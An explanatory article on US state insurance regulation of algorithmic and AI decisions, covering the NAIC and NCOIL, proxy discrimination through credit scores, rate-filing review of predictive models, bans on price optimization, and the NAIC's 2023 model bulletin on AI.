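# State Insurance Regulation of Algorithmic Decisions in the United States

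## How states regulate insurance and where insurers use algorithms

American states oversee the statistical models and AI systems that insurers use to choose customers, set prices and decide claims. The United States has no national insurance regulator. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, leaves insurance regulation to the states. Each state has an insurance department, and these departments were already checking insurers' prices and conduct long before pricing formulas were called algorithms.

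### What an insurance department does

Most states call the head of the insurance department the commissioner; others use superintendent or director. Voters elect some commissioners, and governors appoint most of the rest.

A company needs a license from the state insurance department before it can sell insurance in the state. The agents who sell its policies and the adjusters who assess claims need licenses too. The department then monitors the company's solvency, meaning whether it will have the money to pay claims that may arrive years later. State rules govern its reserves and investments, and examiners review its books.

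The rest of a state insurance department's work concerns customers. In many lines of insurance, companies submit their policy wording and prices to the department. Some states require approval before a new price takes effect, while others let the insurer start charging it and may object later. Statutes on unfair trade practices cover advertising, refusals to insure, cancellations and claims handling. They also ban unfair discrimination, which in insurance law roughly means treating people of similar risk differently without an actuarial reason.

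An insurer is "domestic" in the state under whose law it is organized and "foreign" in every other state where it does business. The home state takes the lead on solvency, while each state where the insurer sells regulates its prices and treatment of customers there. An insurer that covers drivers in forty states can therefore face questions from forty insurance departments about one pricing model.

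### The NAIC and NCOIL

The commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), founded in 1871 and governed by the chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC writes standards, collects data, trains examiners and gives regulators a place to work out common positions. It cannot license a company, fine one or approve a price. Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents, calls it an advisory body. That is legally accurate, but the NAIC has more influence than the term suggests because its members are the regulators themselves.

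The NAIC's main product is the model law, a text for states to copy. A draft needs a two-thirds vote in the responsible committee and another in the full membership, and a commissioner who votes yes commits to spending resources on getting it adopted in their state. Each legislature then decides whether to adopt it. Several model laws never reach a legislature, according to IRMI's *What Is an Insurance Model Law*, and states that take one up may amend it. A bulletin explains how a state's insurance department interprets existing law. It is quicker because a commissioner can issue one without a vote of the legislature. The NAIC used a bulletin for its 2023 model text on AI.

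The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which dates from 1969, is an organization of state legislators, most of whom sit on their states' insurance committees. NCOIL also writes model laws but cannot enact them, so a member has to introduce the text in their own legislature. Its overlap with the NAIC has long caused tension. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NCOIL members fight for lead role in insurance regulation*, Thomas Considine, then NCOIL's chief executive, argued that legislators should write the model laws and regulators the model regulations, but conceded that "it doesn't work that way."

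Both bodies have taken up AI. Legislators from New York and Oklahoma sponsored NCOIL's draft *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for discussion in one of the council's committees. In spring 2026, the same committee passed a nonbinding resolution on state regulation of insurers' AI, according to the council's newsletter (NCOIL, 2026).

### GLMs, machine learning, generative AI and agents

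The standard pricing tool in insurance is the generalized linear model, or GLM. An actuary takes several years of policies and claims and estimates how the expected cost of a policy varies with each rating factor, such as the driver's age or accident record. In the usual form the logarithm of the expected cost is a sum:

ln(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes the customer, and each b is a number the actuary estimates from the data. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, a base cost times one multiplier per factor. Say the base is $500 a year, and the multipliers are 1.6 for a driver aged 19, 1.2 for a recent accident and 0.9 for a car kept in a garage overnight. The expected cost is 500 × 1.6 × 1.2 × 0.9, or $864, to which the insurer adds expenses and profit. Actuaries call the multipliers relativities. They fit in a table, where a regulator can see the 1.6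 and ask for the data behind it.

Other machine-learning models do not produce such a table. A common type, the tree ensemble, adds up the output of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each of which sorts customers by a few yes-or-no questions. The program finds combinations of factors that nobody specified in advance, which can make predictions more accurate but individual prices harder to explain.

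GLMs and tree ensembles both produce a number or a category. Generative AI produces new content, such as a letter to a customer or a summary of a medical file. An agent carries out a series of steps, such as looking up information, updating records and moving a case along. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, drew these distinctions for state regulators at an August 2026 meeting, whose minutes appear in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Imsirovic warned that generative output can sound confident when it is wrong, and that an agent's mistake can set off others before a person steps in. The stakes also depend on what a system is used for. A traditional predictive score that decides whether someone gets coverage matters more than an agent that changes a mailing address.

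Whether a GLM counts as AI depends on the definition, and regulators have changed theirs. The draft questionnaire for examiners in the same August 2026 papers treats GLMs as one machine-learning technique among many but gives them a separate column so that a department can leave them out.

### One driver's policy

Before a 19-year-old applies for insurance on a first car, an insurer may already have used AI to target them with online ads. Targeted online advertising is the most common marketing use of AI among insurers. Outside vendors supply most of the models, and some of the marketing systems that auto insurers use run without human intervention.

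The driver applies online and gives their age, address and car details. The insurer adds outside data, typically the driving record, past claims and, where the state allows it, a score based on credit history. In underwriting, the insurer then decides whether to accept the driver and in which risk class. Auto insurers told the NAIC that they used or were working on models that assign the class and models that automatically approve or refuse applicants.

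The insurer then sets the price, usually with a formula based on a generalized linear model (GLM). It may use other machine learning to set some of the relativities or to build a risk score that enters the formula as another factor. Auto and home insurers mostly develop their pricing and underwriting models in-house. They must also justify their prices to the state in a set of documents called a rate filing.

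Six or twelve months later the policy comes up for renewal. A model can rescore the driver, and the insurer may raise the premium, offer a discount or decline to renew.

Auto insurers use the most models after a driver has an accident. One assigns the claim to an adjuster, another assesses photographs of the damage, and another estimates the claim's final cost. A fraud model flags suspicious claims for investigation and can send low-risk claims through a faster process. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, a review of the NAIC's survey data, that insurers mostly use their own models to assign and approve claims and vendors' models to calculate settlement amounts. In claims and fraud detection, the systems more often support a person's decision than replace it. Insurers have also begun to use generative AI to write summaries for adjusters.

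State insurance departments can inspect an insurer's pricing model because the insurer has to file support for its prices. Insurers ordinarily make no comparable filing for the models they use to value claims, so departments are likely to learn about those models from a complaint or an examination.

### How many insurers use AI

The NAIC's working group on AI surveyed insurers one line of insurance at a time. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the main percentages from these surveys, and Cole and colleagues list the dates and participating states.

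| Line | Insurers answered in | States | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or are exploring AI | GLMs counted as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | 2021 | 9 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2023 | 10 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 14 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | Nov. 2024 – Jan. 2025 | 16 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The shares include companies that had only a prototype or a research project. For health insurers, the NAIC (2025) also published a narrower figure, 84% already using AI. Cole and colleagues report that 84% as the broad figure for health, but the figure comparable to the other lines is 92%. The samples leave out most small companies, since an auto insurer had to write more than $75 million in premiums to be included, and the usual threshold for a health insurer was $250 million.

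The auto and home surveys did not count generalized linear models (GLMs) as AI, but the life and health surveys did, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner. An insurer that used only GLMs would therefore count as a user in the life survey but not in the auto survey, so the real gap between auto and life insurers is probably wider than the reported 88 percent against 58 percent. Of the 67 life insurers with no current or prospective AI use, 48 said they saw no compelling business reason for it.

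Uses also differ by line. Among auto insurers, 80% named claims, the most common use, and 40% named rating. Life insurers concentrated on marketing (80%) and underwriting (75%). Health insurers used AI to detect fraud and manage patients' use of care, but none had a model in production for calculating rating factors. This is probably in large part because federal law limits individual and small-group health premiums to a few factors such as age, location and tobacco use. Insurers also reported using AI in prior authorization, the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. For individual health plans, 52 insurers reported using AI to approve requests and 9 to deny them.

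The auto figures date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and no NAIC survey has since replaced them. Newer evidence is more limited. In a 2026 AM Best survey with more than 150 respondents, nearly 60% expected AI to transform their business model significantly within one to three years, and named data readiness, security and old computer systems as the main obstacles. On actual use, Imsirovic told the regulators in August 2026 that AI agents in insurance were mostly in early pilots, doing low-stakes jobs such as answering common questions. California's insurance department wants insurers to report by December 30, 2026 how they use and govern AI and what they buy from vendors, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

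### Why insurance is a test case

State insurance departments already have statutes that, according to the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), apply whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. Most arguments about state AI law instead concern powers that a state would have to create. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with a model ordinarily files nothing with any state agency, and a legislature that wants to change this needs a new statute and someone to enforce it.

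The departments can also demand documents. Sixteen states ran the health survey, which 93 companies answered, under their legal authority to examine insurers' conduct. Where a state requires prior approval, the commissioner can block a pricing model before an insurer uses it to charge customers.

Insurance illustrates what is at risk in a fight over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can sometimes bar states from regulating a subject at all. State AI laws that cover many industries are new, so a federal ban on state AI rules would displace them before they had much effect. In insurance, the ban could displace supervision that is already in operation, unless the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 prevents it.

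State insurance departments have limited staff and limited access to information for reviewing insurers' algorithms. Together they had 10,857 staff and $1.625 billion in budgets in 2021, according to NAIC figures in PropertyCasualty360's *5 biggest state insurance department budgets* (2021). Those employees handle everything from agents' licenses to insolvent companies, so far fewer can be available to examine a pricing model. About 16% of the home insurers and 12% of the health insurers in the NAIC's surveys said they used third-party data or models under contracts that limit what regulators may see. A separate NAIC group is working on rules for getting that information.

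## The ban on unfair discrimination and the review of pricing models

Nearly every state prohibits rates for personal insurance, such as auto and home policies, that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate earns the insurer too much for the risk it takes on, and an inadequate one may leave it without the money to pay claims. Those two limits concern the total an insurer collects, while the ban on unfair discrimination concerns how it divides that total among its customers. Most disputes over pricing algorithms are about this ban.

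### What counts as unfair discrimination

Two of the NAIC's model rating laws define prices as unfairly discriminatory when, after allowing for practical limits, they do not "reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses." The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) gives this definition alongside the ratemaking principles of the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), the professional body for actuaries who price property and casualty insurance. Under the fourth principle, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is an actuarially sound estimate of all the future costs of taking on one customer's risk.

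On this actuarial reading, price follows expected cost, which can conflict with the everyday idea of equal treatment. If one driver's expected claims are $864 a year and another's are $500, an insurer that charges both the same premium discriminates unfairly.

Most states' unfair trade practices statutes include a version of another NAIC model act, which also prohibits unfair discrimination in both coverage and price between people of the same class and essentially the same hazard.

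Legislatures can also forbid a factor outright. The model trade practices act bars an insurer from refusing coverage because of race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, and states add their own lists for pricing. Some states bar auto insurers from using education or occupation. The lists still change. In September 2026 California's commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to bar marital status from auto rates, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). These bans matter only for factors that predict cost, since the cost standard already excludes the rest. They can therefore conflict with the requirement that prices track cost.

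### How a credit score can carry part of the effect of race

Suppose an auto insurer covers 2,000 drivers, half from racial group A and half from group B. It sets prices using one permitted factor, a credit score that is either good or poor, and never records anyone's race. The invented figures below give the number of drivers and the expected yearly claims per driver for each combination of group and score.

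| | Good score | Poor score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 drivers, $500 each | 300 drivers, $600 each |
| Group B | 300 drivers, $600 each | 700 drivers, $700 each |
| Average cost, all drivers | $530 | $670 |

Within each group, drivers with poor scores cost the insurer $100 more than drivers with good scores. At the same score, drivers in group B cost $100 more than drivers in group A. Suppose the difference between the groups arises because everyone in group B lives where traffic is heavier, and the insurer does not measure traffic.

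The insurer's model contains only the score, so it averages over the two groups. Before expenses and profit, the price for a good score is (700 × 500 + 300 × 600) / 1,000, or $530, and the price for a poor score is (300 × 600 + 700 × 700) / 1,000, or $670. The difference is $140, but a poor score by itself goes with only $100 of extra cost. The other $40 comes from race. Drivers in Group B cost $100 more than those in Group A with the same score, and they make up 70% of the drivers with poor scores but 30% of those with good scores, so the effect is (0.7 − 0.3) × $100 = $40. This is proxy discrimination, because the permitted variable predicts cost partly by standing in for the forbidden one.

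An insurer that knew each driver's race could remove the $40 by estimating the score's effect within each group, then charging everyone the average over both groups. Drivers with a good score would pay $550 and those with a poor score would pay $650. Total premiums would stay at $1.2 million.

Under the actuarial reading, the original prices of $530 and $670 are lawful because each equals the average cost of its class and race was not an input to the model. The corrected prices look doubtful, because drivers with good scores would pay $20 more than the average cost of their class.

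If the law also covers proxy effects, prices of $530 and $670 fail, while $550 and $650 pass. If it covers disparate impact, meaning a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group, even the corrected prices can be challenged, because more of group B has poor scores and its members would pay $620 on average, against $580 in group A. The insurer would then normally have to show that the score serves a legitimate purpose and that no less harmful alternative would work as well. An even stricter rule, which statisticians call demographic parity, requires equal average prices. If the score is the only pricing factor, everyone would have to pay $600.

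If the insurer starts to measure traffic, the score's effect drops to its true $100. The score is no longer a proxy, and every driver's price matches their cost. But the gap between the two groups' average prices grows from $56 under the original model to $140. Critics could also say that traffic had become the new proxy, since it separates the groups perfectly in this example. A rule against proxy effects and a rule against disparate impact can therefore call for opposite changes to a pricing model.

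Pricing models in use have dozens of variables, and the more flexible models can combine them to reconstruct a trait that was left out. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, compared a generalized linear model (GLM) with a tree ensemble, using gender as the protected trait. The tree ensemble predicted claims more accurately but produced wider gender disparities.

### The dispute over proxy effects

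Insurers hold that the actuarial reading is current law. When the NAIC circulated draft guidance on predictive models, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, objected that the draft told regulators to apply a proxy or disparate-impact standard to every rating factor. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* argues that such a change has "no basis in controlling law" and that a white paper cannot make it. Many actuaries add that an insurer that ignores a real cost difference overcharges its low-risk customers, who can leave for a competitor and stop subsidizing high-risk ones.

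Consumer advocates and some regulators answer that banning the use of race means little if an insurer can get part of the same result through a correlated variable. A test for intent would not catch this, because the $40 in the example arises without anyone intending it. They can also point out that the definition requires prices to reflect cost differences "equitably," a word that would add nothing if any statistical correlation were enough.

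The insurers' best reply is that leaving race out already gives group B a discount. In the example, the group pays $628 on average and costs $670. The drivers who lose most are those in group A with poor scores, who pay $670 for a $600 risk. Advocates can accept this arithmetic and still object, because where people live, and how heavy the traffic is there, partly reflects decades of housing segregation, and prices based on cost pass on its effects.

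Correcting for race is also difficult in practice because insurers generally do not collect data on it, and regulators tend to dislike methods that infer it from names. In August 2024, Ken Williams of the CAS gave this as one finding of the society's research, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2024). Williams also warned that corrections for bias can create other unintended problems.

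The size of the proxy effect matters as much as the principle. The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study of auto insurance found that credit-based scores still predicted claims after it controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, so most of their predictive power did not come from race. Newer CAS research points in the same direction. Williams reported a smaller link between credit scores and race than expected, and more concern about location and especially homeownership, so credit scores may not be the worst proxy even though they draw the most political attention.

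Based on the statutory text alone, insurers have the stronger argument that disparate impact is not unfair discrimination, because the rating laws define unfairness by expected losses and expenses and do not mention protected groups. Whether the laws bar proxies for race is a closer question, since a state that forbids race as a rating factor has some reason to be concerned about a variable that stands in for it. Legislatures can settle both questions, and Colorado's did so by defining unfair discrimination in its own statute. In home insurance, plaintiffs have also argued disparate impact in federal fair-housing suits.

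### From filing to decision

Some states require the commissioner to approve a new price before an insurer can use it, and others have less strict rules. Under file-and-use, the insurer files the price and may then use it, while under use-and-file it may start charging the price and file it soon afterwards. Flex rating requires approval only for changes above a set size. A few states require no filing in some lines of insurance.

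Under prior approval, an insurer can't use a new price until it has answered the department's questions, though many departments have a deadline, often 30 days. Under the other systems, customers may already be paying the price while the department is still asking about the model behind it.

Illinois was one of two states that changed their rules in 2026. It had applied the three-part test only to workers' compensation and medical malpractice insurance. In August, its governor signed bills that let the insurance department review rate changes for home and auto policies, despite opposition from Bloomington's two insurers (Hancock, 2026, *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*). The auto law takes effect in July 2027. Supporters said that Illinois and Wyoming had been the only states without such authority (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Gov. Pritzker signs bill into law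 allowing motorists to challenge car insurance*).

California, a prior-approval state where consumer groups can take part in rate cases, created an alternative approval process. In *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, Balber (2026) objected on behalf of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog that the process shuts the public out and would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings.

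Most filings arrive through SERFF, the electronic system that all the states share. An insurer first justifies the overall rate change, using several years of premiums, claims and expenses that its actuaries adjust for expected trends. It then uses its pricing model to justify how it spreads the change across customers. For each rating factor, the filing lists the current multiplier, the one the model indicates and the one the insurer has selected.

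Suppose the current multiplier for a 19-year-old is 1.4 and the new model indicates 1.6. The insurer might select 1.5 to soften the increase. A reviewer would probably accept that, since 1.5 lies between the two. The insurer would need to explain a selection of 1.3, because it moves away from the indicated figure.

### What reviewers ask about a model

In April 2021, the NAIC's members adopted a white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, as guidance for this work. States do not have to follow it. It lists the information a regulator may want about a GLM used in auto or home insurance and ranks each item by how early in a review it matters. The NAIC (2025) attached the white paper to a draft manual for its own model reviewers.

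| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin | Data sources; a definition of every variable; the inputs to any vendor's score; statistical tests |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the simplest models | Whether national data fits the state; how each factor relates to risk; the effect on renewal premiums |
| 3 | If concerns remain | A rational explanation for each predictor; correlations between predictors |
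| 4 | If concerns are serious | Variables tested and dropped; sample records with the model's output |

Several of the questions are ordinary checks against false patterns. A reviewer looks at how the insurer tested the model on data not used to build it, and questions variables with a p-value above 5%. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the variable had no real effect.) Even a very low p-value is weak evidence if the insurer tried many similar variables and kept the one with the lowest value. Among 1,000 variables with no real effect, about one would have a p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance. A reviewer can catch this by checking the list of variables that the insurer tested and rejected.

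Reviewers may also compare the model's multipliers with those calculated from one attribute at a time. If drivers with some attribute have below-average claims and a multiplier of 0.7 on that basis, but the model assigns them 1.25, the insurer has to explain the reversal. There may be a good reason, for example that the attribute is common among otherwise careful drivers. A shift from 1.5 to 1.25 would be unremarkable because both multipliers are above average.

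A credit-based score usually comes from an outside vendor and enters the insurer's model as a single number. Under the guidance, the reviewer treats that score as a separate model, asks for its variables and data sources, and checks whether the department has already approved it. With credit and telematics models, however, a reviewer can readily see the score but not the data needed to reproduce it.

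The disruption analysis shows most directly how a new plan would affect customers. The insurer reprices its current policies under the plan and reports how many premiums would rise or fall and by how much, including the largest changes. Reviewers also ask how customers can check outside data about themselves and correct errors.

The draft drew industry objections. *R Street Comments on CASTF Predictive Model White Paper* (2019), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argued that the guidance set new standards under the label of best practices and called for data that could expose trade secrets. The institute's *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* complained that Washington and Maine had started to demand more detail about models that use credit-based scores before the NAIC had finished its guidance.

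The final text met some of these objections. The NAIC described the list as an aid for regulators and did not change the legal standard. A reviewer may ask for a rational explanation of why a variable predicts cost, but the NAIC wrote that proof of causation is "neither practical nor expected." It listed disparate impact and proxies for protected classes as outside the paper's scope. At Level 1, a reviewer still checks that outside data has no obvious correlation with protected classes, but the guidance contains no test for this, so the check depends on the reviewer's judgment.

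### Who does the reviewing

Many departments lack the actuaries to review pricing models, and since 2019 a small NAIC team has reviewed models for them at no charge. The team puts its reports in a confidential database that regulators in participating states can search. It does not recommend approval or rejection, and it leaves each state to judge whether a variable correlates with race or has a disparate impact.

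Demand soon exceeded the team's capacity. The team had aimed for a wait of about 30 days, but by August 2024 the wait had grown to nine months, so the NAIC stopped accepting new models. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, told colleagues that states faced an overwhelming volume of filings and suggested massively expanding the NAIC's staff.

The 2025 draft manual instead limited the team's reviews. The team would concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors operating in at least ten states, and would start at most two reviews a month for any one state. That makes sense if a few models price most policies, but an unusual model from a small insurer could get less scrutiny. The draft allows exceptions for innovative methods, though.

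### Price optimization

In 2014 and 2015, regulators used the cost standard to challenge price optimization and largely won. In the form they objected to, insurers adjust a customer's price according to how much of an increase that person will accept before switching to another insurer. For example, if two equally risky drivers each have an expected cost of $864, an insurer could add $20 to the premium of the one who compares quotes every year and $90 to the premium of the one who never does.

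The simplest form of price optimization adjusts the multipliers in an existing rating plan to meet a business goal, such as keeping more customers. Another form adds a new factor to the plan, taken from a model of customer demand. The most detailed form sets a price for each policy from its cost and the customer's likely response. Insurers argued that the simplest form treats everyone with the same risk profile alike and that critics were objecting to the most detailed one.

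Consumer advocates said that optimization would hurt low-income and minority customers because they shop around less. The evidence was mixed. One industry poll found that 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought auto insurance, compared with 61% of those with incomes above $100,000. Another survey found that 21% of the poorest households had shopped within the past year, compared with 26% of the richest, but that Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped.

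Regulators could act without settling that point, since willingness to pay has nothing to do with the cost of insuring someone. Maryland moved first, in October 2014, and ordered insurers to stop and refile their rates by January 1. Ohio, California, Florida and others followed in 2015. New York began by demanding answers from insurers about their methods. In November 2015 the NAIC's actuarial task force listed four practices as inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination:

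- pricing by how sensitive a customer is to price;
- pricing by a customer's tendency to shop around;
- adjusting an individual's price to retain them;
- pricing by a customer's tendency to ask questions or complain.

The full membership adopted the paper in April 2016. Bressler's *Price Optimization Has Been Addressed in 18 Jurisdictions to Date*, a law firm's list, names 18 jurisdictions that took a position.

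The task force left insurers room to select a rate between the current one and the one the data indicates, if they have a reasonable basis for it, and to phase in large increases over a few renewals. Price optimization is hard to detect. In a 2013 vendor survey, 45% of large insurers said they used some form of it, yet regulators reported few filings that mentioned it. The NAIC paper therefore included questions for reviewers to ask, such as what the model maximizes and under which constraints. A ban that depends on insurers' answers will probably be hard to enforce.

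### Credit scores and telematics

The cost standard restricts price optimization but tends to protect credit scoring. A regulator who dislikes credit scores cannot easily argue that they are unrelated to cost, so opponents usually need a new rule. Georgia's commissioner-elect, Keisha Waites, said in November 2026 that she would ask the legislature to ban credit scores and ZIP codes, arguing that they have nothing to do with risk.

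Waites's reason is weak. The Federal Trade Commission found that credit-based scores predict both the number and the total cost of auto claims, as noted in R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026), an opinion piece against the plan. A better argument for a ban is that, even though the scores predict claims, it is unfair to charge people more for past financial trouble, or that the scores predict claims partly by standing in for race. A ban would also raise premiums for some drivers. If the insurer in the example above dropped the score, drivers with good scores, including the 300 in group B, would pay $600 instead of $530.

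According to the institute, California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan restrict or ban credit scoring, and a court overturned Washington State's attempt to do so. In *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers’ use of credit scores*, Davidson (2026) reported in August that Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats in Congress had asked for data on how home insurers set prices, with a focus on credit scores.

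Telematics seems to offer a way to resolve this dispute. A device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records speed, braking, mileage and time of day, and the insurer bases the price on how the person drives. Williams told regulators that age and gender become less useful as rating factors once an insurer has this data. The CAS could not confirm whether the same is true of credit-based scores.

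Telematics also gives insurers a detailed record of their customers' movements, and a surcharge for night driving falls on people who work night shifts. California has let auto insurers use telematics to verify mileage but not to price driving behavior. A bill to allow discounts for good driving was moving through the legislature in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

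### Decisions outside rate review

Rate review covers the price of a policy once an insurer has agreed to sell it. It often does not cover the underwriting rules that determine who gets an offer. States differ on whether insurers must file these rules, and the task force's price optimization paper excludes risk selection and marketing.

The boundary between rating and underwriting leaves a gap in the review of pricing models. An insurance group often owns several companies that charge different rates for the same coverage. Under the task force's definitions, placing a customer in a price tier within one company counts as rating, but placing the customer in one company rather than another counts as underwriting. A model that sends a driver to the group's more expensive company can therefore raise the premium without appearing in the rating plan that the department reviews.

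Regulators also review some lines of insurance less closely. States generally review the wording of life insurance policies but not their premiums, so a model that sorts life applicants into risk classes seldom appears in a rate filing. Many states exempt large commercial policies from rate filing. The NAIC wrote its predictive-model guidance for auto and home pricing and left other uses for later.

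With fewer requests for rate increases to process, regulators are paying more attention to how insurers build rates and make underwriting decisions, according to an AM Best outlook summarized in *With Rates on the Level, ‘Stable’ Personal Lines Move to Growth* (Hemenway, 2026). The trade practices statutes already cover refusals to insure, whichever model produced them. But insurers do not have to justify those decisions in advance, so the department has to find problems itself.

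## The NAIC model bulletin

Rate review covers the models behind filed prices. The NAIC's main text on insurers' other uses of algorithms, from choosing customers to paying claims, is the model bulletin on AI that its members adopted on December 4, 2023. A commissioner who adopts it inserts the state's name and statute numbers and sends it to every insurer licensed there. The nine-page bulletin (NAIC, 2023) cites the laws that already apply, defines its terms, describes the program the NAIC expects each insurer to run and lists the documents a regulator may request.

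### The laws behind it

The bulletin relies on five NAIC model laws, and each commissioner replaces them with the state's versions. The last column below gives invented examples of how an algorithm could lead to a breach.

| Model law | What it does | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Trade Practices Act | Bans unfair discrimination, deceptive advertising and other listed practices | An underwriting model refuses some applicants and accepts others with the same risk |
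| Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act | Sets standards for investigating and settling claims | A model denies claims that nobody investigates |
| Property and Casualty Model Rating Law | Bans excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates | A pricing model charges drivers with equal expected costs different rates |
| Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act | Makes insurers report each year on how they govern themselves | An insurer reports an AI oversight committee that does not exist |
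| Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law | Sets out how a department investigates insurers' conduct | An insurer withholds a model's records from an examiner |

The disclosure and surveillance laws cover what an insurer must report and hand over, so a department can use them without showing that any customer was harmed.

### What the definitions include

The NAIC defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates predictions, recommendations, content or other output that influences decisions. This seems broad enough to cover a GLM, which predicts cost, but regulators are unsure how far the definition extends. In August 2025 Shannen Logue of Pennsylvania's insurance department said that it might leave out some models, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). This uncertainty matters little for pricing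 because the bulletin separately defines a predictive model, roughly as the use of algorithms on past data to find patterns and predict outcomes. GLMs easily fit that definition, and the most detailed parts of the bulletin concern predictive models.

The other important term, "adverse consumer outcome," means a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates the standards the department enforces. If an insurer uses a model to refuse coverage to a 19-year-old driver, the refusal harms the driver, but it counts as an adverse consumer outcome only if it was unlawful. Because the program aims to reduce the risk of such outcomes, it is in effect a program for complying with existing insurance law.

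The bulletin expects insurers to apply stricter controls where the potential harm is greater, and it measures harm by its economic severity. That measure works well for an overpriced auto policy but poorly for health insurance, where a delay in surgery can also damage a patient's health.

### The AIS Program

The NAIC expects each insurer to write and maintain a program for the responsible use of AI systems, which it calls an AIS Program. The program covers any system that makes or supports a decision in a regulated part of the business, whether the insurer built or bought it.

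Senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees should be responsible for the program. The insurer sets out who has authority at each stage of a system's life, from proposal to retirement, and how staff report problems. The NAIC suggests a committee drawn from departments such as underwriting, claims, data science and legal. An insurer can make the program part of its existing risk management or borrow from the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

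The risk controls begin with an inventory of models, so that the insurer knows which ones to supervise. For each predictive model, the insurer should document its purpose, how staff developed it and where the data came from. The insurer should also protect customers' information and keep records.

Testing continues after a model goes into use, to catch what the bulletin calls model drift. For example, an insurer might train a model on 2022 repair bills and find in testing that its estimates of average claim costs are within 3% of the real figure. If parts prices then rise, its estimates may be 15% too low two years later. The insurer will notice only if it keeps comparing the estimates with actual bills.

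The program should also include a way to tell consumers that AI systems are in use and give them a suitable amount of information about those systems. The bulletin does not specify what the notice should contain or when consumers should receive it.

How much of this an insurer needs depends on the kind of decision, the potential harm, how involved people are in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the result to the customer, and how much it relies on outside data and models. The insurer makes this assessment itself, which keeps the burden on small companies reasonable but also lets a careless company rate its own systems as low-risk.

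The NAIC model bulletin does not require any test, set an acceptable error rate or list protected groups. Departments "encourage" insurers to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, and insurers choose their own methods.

The bulletin also reflects the AI of 2023. It defines generative AI, but most of its detailed provisions suit a model with a fixed purpose and a numerical output. In March 2026 Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld of the consulting firm PwC told regulators that governance frameworks built for such models are insufficient for agents. An agent without access to a set of data might obtain it through another agent, according to minutes in the NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). An insurer could write controls for this into its AIS Program, but the bulletin contains little guidance on them.

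### Vendors and requests for documents

For data and models from outside vendors, the insurer should first check that decisions based on them will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer itself. Its contracts should give it the right to audit the vendor, or at least to receive audit reports, and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The insurer should also use those rights. The NAIC qualified the contract terms with the words "where appropriate and available." A large insurer can probably insist on these terms, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

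The last part of the bulletin tells insurers what to expect in an investigation. A regulator may ask for:

- the written AIS Program, and evidence that the insurer follows it;
- the inventory of models that can affect consumers;
- for a model under investigation, its data sources, tests, thresholds and checks for drift;
- vendor contracts, with the insurer's checks and audits of the vendor.

The department can make these requests whether or not the insurer has a written program. It can also ask about outcomes, including adverse ones, and about anything else it considers relevant.

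### What a department could charge

If examiners found that an auto insurer used a purchased model to refuse applicants and had no AIS Program, inventory or test results, a charge of "failing to maintain an AIS Program" would probably not succeed, because a new duty ordinarily needs a statute or a regulation. Kathleen Birrane, the Maryland commissioner who chaired the NAIC committee behind the text, called the bulletin "interpretive." The bulletin ends by acknowledging that insurers may show compliance through "alternative means," including practices that differ from those it describes.

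The department would have to find a breach of an existing law. If the insurer refuses to hand over records, the department can act on the refusal. If the insurer admits that it has no records, it has cooperated, and the department has to examine the applicants the insurer turned down.

Under the NAIC's model trade practices act, a listed practice becomes an offense if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. Unfair decisions by an algorithm fit the second condition more readily than those by a human underwriter, which may be single lapses, because a model applies the same rule to every applicant. The bulletin could help prove the first condition, because an insurer that received it and did nothing will have trouble claiming it was unaware of the risk.

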